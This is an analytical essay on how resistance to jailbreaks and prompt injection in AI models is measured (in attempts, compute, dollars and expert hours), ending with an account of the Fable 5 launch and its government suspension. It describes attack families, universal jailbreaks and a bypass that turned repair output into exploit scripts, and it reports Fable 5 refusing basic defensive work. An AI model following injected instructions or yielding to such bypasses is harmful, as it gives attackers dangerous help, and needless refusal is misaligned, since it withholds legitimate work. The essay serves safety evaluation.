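Success rates for current models are much lower, at least for a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt by an attacker who seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. It covers 54 models, and as of early December 2026 these were the newest with published results on both tests:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
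|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

These figures barely constrain the result of 100 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for one attempt is 1.4%. If attempts are independent and every request has the same chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts would break 76% of requests. If the chances vary across requests and follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.5, the figure is 49%, and with α = 0.1 it is 24%. If 1.4% of the requests always succeed and the others never do, it stays at 1.4%. The model with the lowest rate for one attempt could therefore have a higher rate than the other models at 100.

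Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In the latest, held from November 16 to 27, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker also shows that participants sent 5.7 million messages to a group of 26 models, and 2.8% of these broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, averaging 133 breaks each. The chance that an attempt succeeds evidently depends on the attacker as well as the request, and an average over all participants understates what the successful quarter can do.

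### Agents that read hostile text

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in web pages or email that an AI agent may read. Anthropic has published success rates for these attacks by number of attempts in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models.

In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, strong prompt injection attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A fixed 4.7% chance on each attempt would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The measured rate rises more slowly, which is roughly what one would expect if some targets are far harder than others.

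The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A single rating of the model's resistance would therefore be wrong in at least one of these settings.

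Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did far better. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. They never succeeded in 129 scenarios with agents that use a web browser, but if those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be up to 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those for Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

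### 7,826 harmful requests

The largest recent test of Anthropic's models against jailbreaks is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco used an AI model without safety training to attack Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study appeared in June, and Franco later added Fable 5.1.

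Automated judges make mistakes, and the chance of a false success grows with each attempt. If a judge wrongly reports success once in 1,000 harmless answers, then after 1,000 attempts on each request it will have counted 63% of requests as jailbroken, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every apparent success themselves. Franco had far too many to read, so he sent them to five AI models from different companies and counted a jailbreak only if at least four judged the answer harmful. This panel confirmed between 16% and 94% of the apparent successes, depending on the attack and the model.

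Fixed disguises, which stay the same after a refusal, almost never worked. In roughly 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The table shows the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on all three models, and how the combined result depends on the panel's rule.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that adapts to the model's answers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
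| Single attempt that does not adapt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both, if four of five judges must agree | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Both, if one judge is enough | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| Both, if all five must agree | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 is strongest no matter how many judges must agree, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is weakest depends on that number. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may partly explain Fable 5.1's worse result. The panel saw only answers that a first judge had flagged, so it could not catch any successful attacks that the first judge missed.

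Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of these attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, the adaptive attack succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty reply can count as a success for the defence if the goal is to keep harmful help from attackers. But if the developer later makes Fable 5 less reluctant to answer, much of its advantage against this attack could disappear.

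The averages hide large differences between requests, as in the Beta example. Fable 5.1 gave way on 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation but only about 1% of those about cybersecurity. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where it gave way on 26.7% of attempts and the two Fable models hardly ever failed.

What counts as an attempt also differs between studies. Hughes and colleagues counted each prompt, while Franco counted a whole adaptive search of up to three rounds of prompts. The first round produced about half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from which Franco concludes that further rounds gain an attacker little. But early successes would also be expected if the easiest requests succeed first, and Hughes and colleagues saw success rates keep rising over thousands of attempts. A search that stops after three rounds can't show how many of the remaining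 requests would still fail after 300.

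## What does it cost to break a model?

An attempt can be one prompt that costs a fraction of a cent or a search that runs on a GPU for minutes, so the number of attempts doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. In the 1990s Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure security by the attacker's effort but had no agreed unit for it. People who attack language models now use at least three: arithmetic operations, dollars and hours of expert work.

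### Arithmetic operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate "computational pressure" from the size of each model involved. Running a model with *N* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a text of *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 3.5 trillion operations for a 250-token answer.

Their measure of resistance is the compute to 50% risk. They attack every request on a list step by step, and stop work on a request once it has produced a harmful answer. Let *R*(λ) be the share of requests broken within λ steps, and *C*(λ) the average number of operations spent per request by then. The compute to 50% risk is

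$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\,\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}$$

Suppose there are four requests and each step takes 10 trillion operations. One request breaks at the first step and another at the second. The attacker has then used 10 trillion operations on one request and 20 trillion on each of the other three, so *C*₅₀ is 17.5 trillion.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models that anyone can download against three families of attack, with up to ten steps per request. A gradient attack uses the model's internal values to search for text that makes it comply, a rewriting attack has a second AI model revise the request after each refusal, and a template attack disguises the request with ready-made wording. The table gives *C*₅₀ in trillions of operations for nine of the models on the larger of two benchmarks.

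| Model | Gradient | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3, before any training as an assistant | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
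| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed to break the model rose 20-fold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for templates. Much of the 20-fold rise comes from model size, because each step of the gradient attack runs the target more than a hundred times and the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. In a template attack, most of the compute goes to the automated judge, which uses about the same amount whatever the target. An attacker who reads the answers himself can skip the judge. Size also helped more against the gradient attack when measured by success rate after ten steps, which doesn't depend on the compute per step. That rate fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack and from 99% to 94% for templates.

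In cryptographic terms, the larger model gained 4.3 bits of security, since 2 to the power 4.3 is about 20. The absolute amounts of computation are also tiny by cryptographic standards. On one GPU, the gradient attacks took three to ten hours for all 200 requests, or one to three minutes each.

Which of two models is harder to break can depend on the attack. Extra safety training made Qwen3 somewhat harder to break with rewriting and templates, but much easier to break with gradients. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used prompts in ordinary language, whereas gradient attacks find strings of text unlike any of those prompts. The most resistant version of Tulu 3 was an intermediate one, and later training halved the effort needed for a template attack. A developer who rated the intermediate version but released the final one would have overstated the released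 model's resistance.

One model can also be much weaker on some topics than on others. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, templates needed about five times as much computation for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. On the second benchmark, the hardest topic needed about three times as much as the easiest.

An attacker can also do some of the computation on a different model. A gradient attack requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they treated as if its weights were secret. The attacks worked on 15% of requests, and the search required only enough computation to run the small model. The attacks never succeeded on half of the requests, but the experiment stopped at ten steps, so more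 computation might have helped.

### Dollars

Someone who attacks a commercial model over the internet pays the developer's price per token, however much computation each token takes. FAR.AI therefore measures resistance to attack in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four companies' flagship models as of July 2026.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. They tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

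To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
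|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

The average cost is the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. It excludes the work of building the toolkit, so it applies only to an attacker who already has one. The expert's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones, at 77% versus 6% against Grok 4.5 and 46% versus 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, and they mostly succeeded in the same places as the random ones.

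FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain. The technical results support a weaker claim, because an attack needed to work in only one domain to count, and none was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology. Ten of the expert's attacks had worked in that domain against the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

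Three automated judges decided whether an answer was harmful enough to count as a success. When people checked 600 answers, the judges had wrongly reported success in 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The judges may miss fewer successes when an attack works well, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. Missed successes probably don't explain the zeros, because the people who checked the judges also read 200 answers from two strong earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in the end found no harmful help.

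The two models with no universal jailbreaks were protected in different ways. When Timm and colleagues made the 360 requests without any attack, filters blocked every one sent to Claude Fable 5 before the model could answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, filters blocked most requests about biology and hacking but few in the other domains, where the model itself almost always refused. The leaderboard does not measure how many harmless requests each system blocks, so a developer could improve its result just by widening the classifier margin.

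The test's biggest gap is that it left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues excluded them because a separate search for each attack and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where prepared attacks tend to stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models that look best. In Franco's study, an adaptive attack got harmful help from Claude Fable 5 on 5% of requests, although that is far from a universal jailbreak.

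FAR.AI presents the test as a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards". To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date protection, so that attackers can't reliably get dangerous help with any known or easily discovered combination of these building blocks. Because other companies already run defences that stop these attacks, failing the test is much more informative than passing it, which FAR.AI doesn't treat as proof that a model is secure.

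### What "none found" supports

If each random attack has a probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 failures, *p* is below about 0.3%. This is a useful result, since Grok's rate was 6.3%. But 0.3% of more than 100 million possible combinations is over 300,000, so the test can't rule out hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 built from the same parts.

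The bound also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. If Timm and colleagues had tested Grok with 40 random attacks, there would have been a 7% chance that none worked, and they could then have concluded that the success rate was below 7.5%. That would have been correct for random attacks, but 77% of the expert's attacks worked. The 1,000 failures give no bound for attacks that adapt to the target.

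Timm and colleagues also turn the zeros into dollars. They imagine an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, tests each on eight requests, and drops it if it works on fewer than half. To confirm that a promising one is universal takes 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with conventional error rates. The expected cost is roughly

$$\text{price per request} \times \text{requests per combination} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{correction for near-duplicates}$$

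The correction is needed because ten variations on one trick give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different tricks. The resulting cost ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for hacking for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the quick test on eight requests pays several times more.

Timm and colleagues estimate how many combinations an attacker has to try on average by dividing the number tested by the number that worked, after some weighting. If none worked, they divide by 3 instead of zero, because 3 is the largest expected number of successes compatible with finding none. With 1,000 combinations tested, that comes to about 333 tries. They conclude with 95% confidence that anyone who finds a universal jailbreak in this way will have to spend more than $14,200.

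That claim is too strong, because the calculation bounds only the average cost. If success takes 333 combinations on average, an attacker has roughly a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 33, at about a tenth of the average cost.

The bound also depends on how much the tester spent. Trying 333 combinations costs about a third as much as trying 1,000, so the method gives a bound of about a third of the cost of the full test. A tester who ran ten times as many attacks without success would report a bound ten times as high for the same model. Dollar bounds from different tests are therefore comparable only if the tests were equally large.

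The report gives the same figure, $14,200, for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker starts with the quick test. By the formula, the figure should differ between models, because their developers charge different prices, and it should be lower for an attacker who starts with the test. It is therefore safer to treat $14,200 as a rough common floor than as a measurement of any one model. All four models have this floor in biology, so the dollar figures don't rank them there.

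### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute has people attack models and records how long they take. It compared two systems released six months apart. Getting past the safeguards on biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the older system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the newer one. Both attacks ended in a universal jailbreak, and the institute has found one in every system it has tested.

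The two times measure different kinds of work. The expert found and applied an already public method against the older system, but the newer one required a new method. In Yee's terms, the seven hours went mostly to discovery, while the 10 minutes is close to the time needed to carry out an attack that others have discovered.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the progress in safeguards mainly to deliberate investment in classifiers and training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

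The time recorded for an attack also leaves out preparation. Davies's team had been attacking models for two years by the time of the talk, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using its own software to send a model thousands of automated prompts. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. A successful attack doesn't always yield something useful, either. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that its tests record whether a model complies, not whether the information is accurate or a novice could use it.

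A more recent report, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, says the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

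For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, the exact wording of its rules and its verdict on each message. UL's safe testers similarly study manufacturing drawings before the clock starts. This access makes the test stricter, but it also means "within hours" isn't an estimate of how long an outsider would need.

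OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, should be harder to break. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages can't be converted into hours of attacker effort, because an attacker needs only one method that works reliably, and the remaining 8.5% might include one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring effort. An automated attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes with a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all of them. Astra did better than its predecessors, but the test leaves out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model, so it can't show how much effort it takes to break the complete system.

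### Three thousand hours without a break

The best-known claim about how many hours it takes to break a model appeared in early 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic had built an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

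The rule for zero failures applies to hours as well as attempts. If an attack has the same chance of succeeding in every hour, 3,000 hours without a successful attack show with 95% confidence that breaking the system takes at least about 1,000 hours on average. The system may still be breakable, and it may not survive another 3,000 hours.

The early version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and opened a public demonstration with eight questions in February 2025. Within a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two systems differed, but one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is consistent with the bound from the first test.

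The hours in the first test were also split among participants, who spent about 16 each on average, so the result is weak evidence about what one person could do by working on the system for months. Davies says the institute's team also worked with Anthropic on the classifiers, and found and reported a number of attacks.

The classifiers were still useful after the public break. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best current safeguards to more than a year of work on such layers of defence.

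### Do the units rank models alike?

Nobody has measured the same models in all three units. Ehghaghi and colleagues used small models that anyone can download, while FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute worked mainly on commercial systems. GPT-5.6 Sol allows the most direct comparison, because three organisations attacked it with very different kinds of effort.

| Tester | Effort | Information about the safeguards | Result |
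|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 1,500 prepared attacks | None beyond ordinary access | No universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI | More than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search | Its own system | Best attack solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks, then 0% after repairs |
| AI Security Institute | Often a matter of hours per jailbreak | Monitor's reasoning, rules and verdicts | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round |

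At a rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's search would have cost about a million dollars. The best attack it found let the model solve 10% of the tasks, compared with 84% when nothing was blocking it. The institute's experts did better with far less computation, because they had long experience and could see how the safeguards responded. Converting expert hours into GPU-hours at any fixed rate would not reconcile these results.

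Timing may explain part of the difference, because FAR.AI tested the released model after OpenAI had worked on fixing the jailbreaks that the institute reported. But the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The results for GPT-5.5 differ in the same way. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, while the institute found one in six hours. If an expert charged $500 an hour, six hours would cost $3,000, far below the $14,200 that FAR.AI calculates for models that withstand its attacks. Both figures can be correct, because FAR.AI's figure is for a random search through prepared attacks, while the $3,000 is for hiring somebody who knows what to look for.

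The rankings are more stable within one kind of attack. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their dollar figures, such as the size of the quick test and the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The amounts changed severalfold, but Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Therefore, even if the amounts mean little, dollar figures from a common test can show which developers have neglected known attacks.

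A single number for a model also hides large differences between topics, whether it measures operations, hours or dollars. The operations needed varied fivefold for one Qwen3 model, and the hours varied about thirtyfold for the model that Davies described. For Grok 4.5, the cost ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to more than $14,200 for biological ones. Which topics are hardest to break differs between models. Commercial developers have concentrated on biology, and it is usually the hardest area to break in their models. In the Qwen3 model, extra safety training helped most against harassment and misinformation, but it made the model easier to break on chemical and biological requests for a given amount of computation.

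An attacker can choose among these routes and will usually take the easiest one available. The resources used in a successful attack, whatever unit they are measured in, are therefore an upper limit on what that attacker needs. A failed attack doesn't show what the other routes would require.

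## What happened when a model with a declared safety margin was released?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with its strongest safeguards to date and an unusually wide classifier margin. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model because of a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, had not got past the margin. Anthropic and the government disagreed about what counts as a failure when a developer deliberately blocks more than it needs to.

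### Before the launch

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards on Fable 5 had to keep those abilities from the public. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

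According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total on red-teaming. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* gives a lower figure, 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. This result puts a bound only on the average effort that attackers like these testers would need.

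The claim also didn't cover narrow jailbreaks, which Anthropic expected. The company said at launch that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. It aimed to make universal ones very hard to find and to limit what narrow ones could extract from the model, and it relied on monitoring, the equivalent of a safe's alarm, to catch attacks that succeeded. To support that monitoring, it began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it says lost it goodwill with them.

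### How the classifier margin works

Many cybersecurity tasks are dual use, meaning they help both attackers and defenders. After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. In this list, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
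| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised test break-ins, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The margin consists mostly of low-risk dual-use requests, along with some benign ones. A hypothetical classifier illustrates the tradeoff in blocking them. It scores each cybersecurity request by how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. Harmless requests have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones 4, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 2 is halfway between the means, and lowering it creates a margin. The last column assumes that attackers can disguise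 every harmful request to lower its score by 3.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Disguised harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.003% | 50% | 16% |
| −2 | practically none | 98% | 0.13% |

Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1 makes the classifier miss far fewer undisguised harmful requests, but harmful requests are rare. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, the lower cut-off catches about two more of them and blocks another 136,000 harmless requests. It still misses half of the disguised harmful requests. To reduce that miss rate to 0.13%, the developer would have to block nearly all requests.

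A larger classifier margin makes the system refuse more of its users' legitimate work or pass more of it to a weaker model, whereas a larger margin on a bridge means the owner spends more on steel and people cross as before. According to CyberScoop, Fable 5's refusals became a joke among security professionals on launch day, when some of them couldn't get it to do basic defensive tasks.

The classifier margin also adds distance only along the classifier's scale of how dangerous a request looks. It works well against harmful requests that look slightly too innocent, but much less well against an unforeseen kind of request that the classifier scores like everyday programming. Similarly, KataGo's great playing strength helped it little against an opponent that built rings.

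Anthropic sees another benefit in the margin, which is that a jailbreak that only just gets past the classifiers may let through only the probably harmless requests in it. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak is more serious because it allows one specific dangerous behaviour. The margin works as a buffer if attackers tend to get through it before they reach anything dangerous, but an attacker who finds an unforeseen way to disguise a dangerous request can bypass it.

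### Three days in June

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated" and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It also said that the method had got the model to continue after refusing but had not affected the classifiers, which are separate systems. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its distinction between the model and the classifiers is real.

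The next report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to help with cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards were supposed to block. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of June 11. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

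An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, citing a "national security threat" without details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that the government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

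### What did the bypass reach?

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but did ordinary repair work on it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, in several steps done partly by hand. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

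Anthropic reports that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work within the margin, and to none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous.

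Its own list of categories makes the first half of that conclusion less certain. Finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk dual use, so it belongs in the margin. But writing exploits is high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are supposed to block even without a margin. A script that proves a repair works may do much the same thing as one that shows how to attack the unrepaired program, so the category depends on the user's intent, which the classifier can't detect.

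The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the code had only simple or already known flaws, and the same approach might also have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. To test that, somebody would have to try the technique on much harder code and compare the results with those of other models.

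David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, described something much more serious. He wrote that a trusted partner had broken the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. He argues that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

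Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter to the company. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson) reports that he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He also said that other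 departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

None of these accounts describes an attack that the technique made possible and that weaker models could not have helped with. The government could still have had a reason to act. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this view, a hole in the safeguards matters because a wider jailbreak might expose the abilities behind them, even if only minor help has come through so far. Anthropic instead judged the jailbreak by the abilities it had already exposed.

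The better approach depends on how often a narrow bypass leads to a broad one. Players who learned one ring attack on KataGo soon found variations that worked on other programs. Red-teamers testing Fable 5 already knew that narrow jailbreaks were possible and had still not found a universal one. The evidence gives some support to Anthropic's position, but even thousands of hours of testing before launch is little guide to what attackers might do with a new lead.

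More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with the company and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that OpenAI's Daybreak, which the government had not restricted, had similar abilities. Many of the signatories had a stake in the outcome because they wanted to use the models for their own work, but they were also well placed to compare the models.

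Some critics of the procedure favour regulation. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that limits on exporting frontier models may sometimes be justified but need clear rules and consistent standards. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked what principled distinctions the department was drawing between advanced models. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers.

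The government does not seem to have had a technical threshold that would have ended the dispute. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) notes that one option was to make sure nobody could jailbreak the models, which may be impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that otherwise, resolving the dispute might depend on a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

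### What the 99% covers

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company says that in a few of the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

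The percentage applies to one known technique, just as KataGo's near-perfect record applied to adversaries it had trained on. Anthropic does not say in its announcement how many attempts it made, how much it varied the wording, or whether the testers could adapt to the new classifier. If the remaining 1% came from chance alone, an attacker could get through by repeating the technique. If the classifier always misses certain versions, the attacker would have to find one of them.

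The government's testers may have had better evidence than this one percentage. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong when the government restricted the model. In the explanation for lifting the controls quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and did not mention a success rate.

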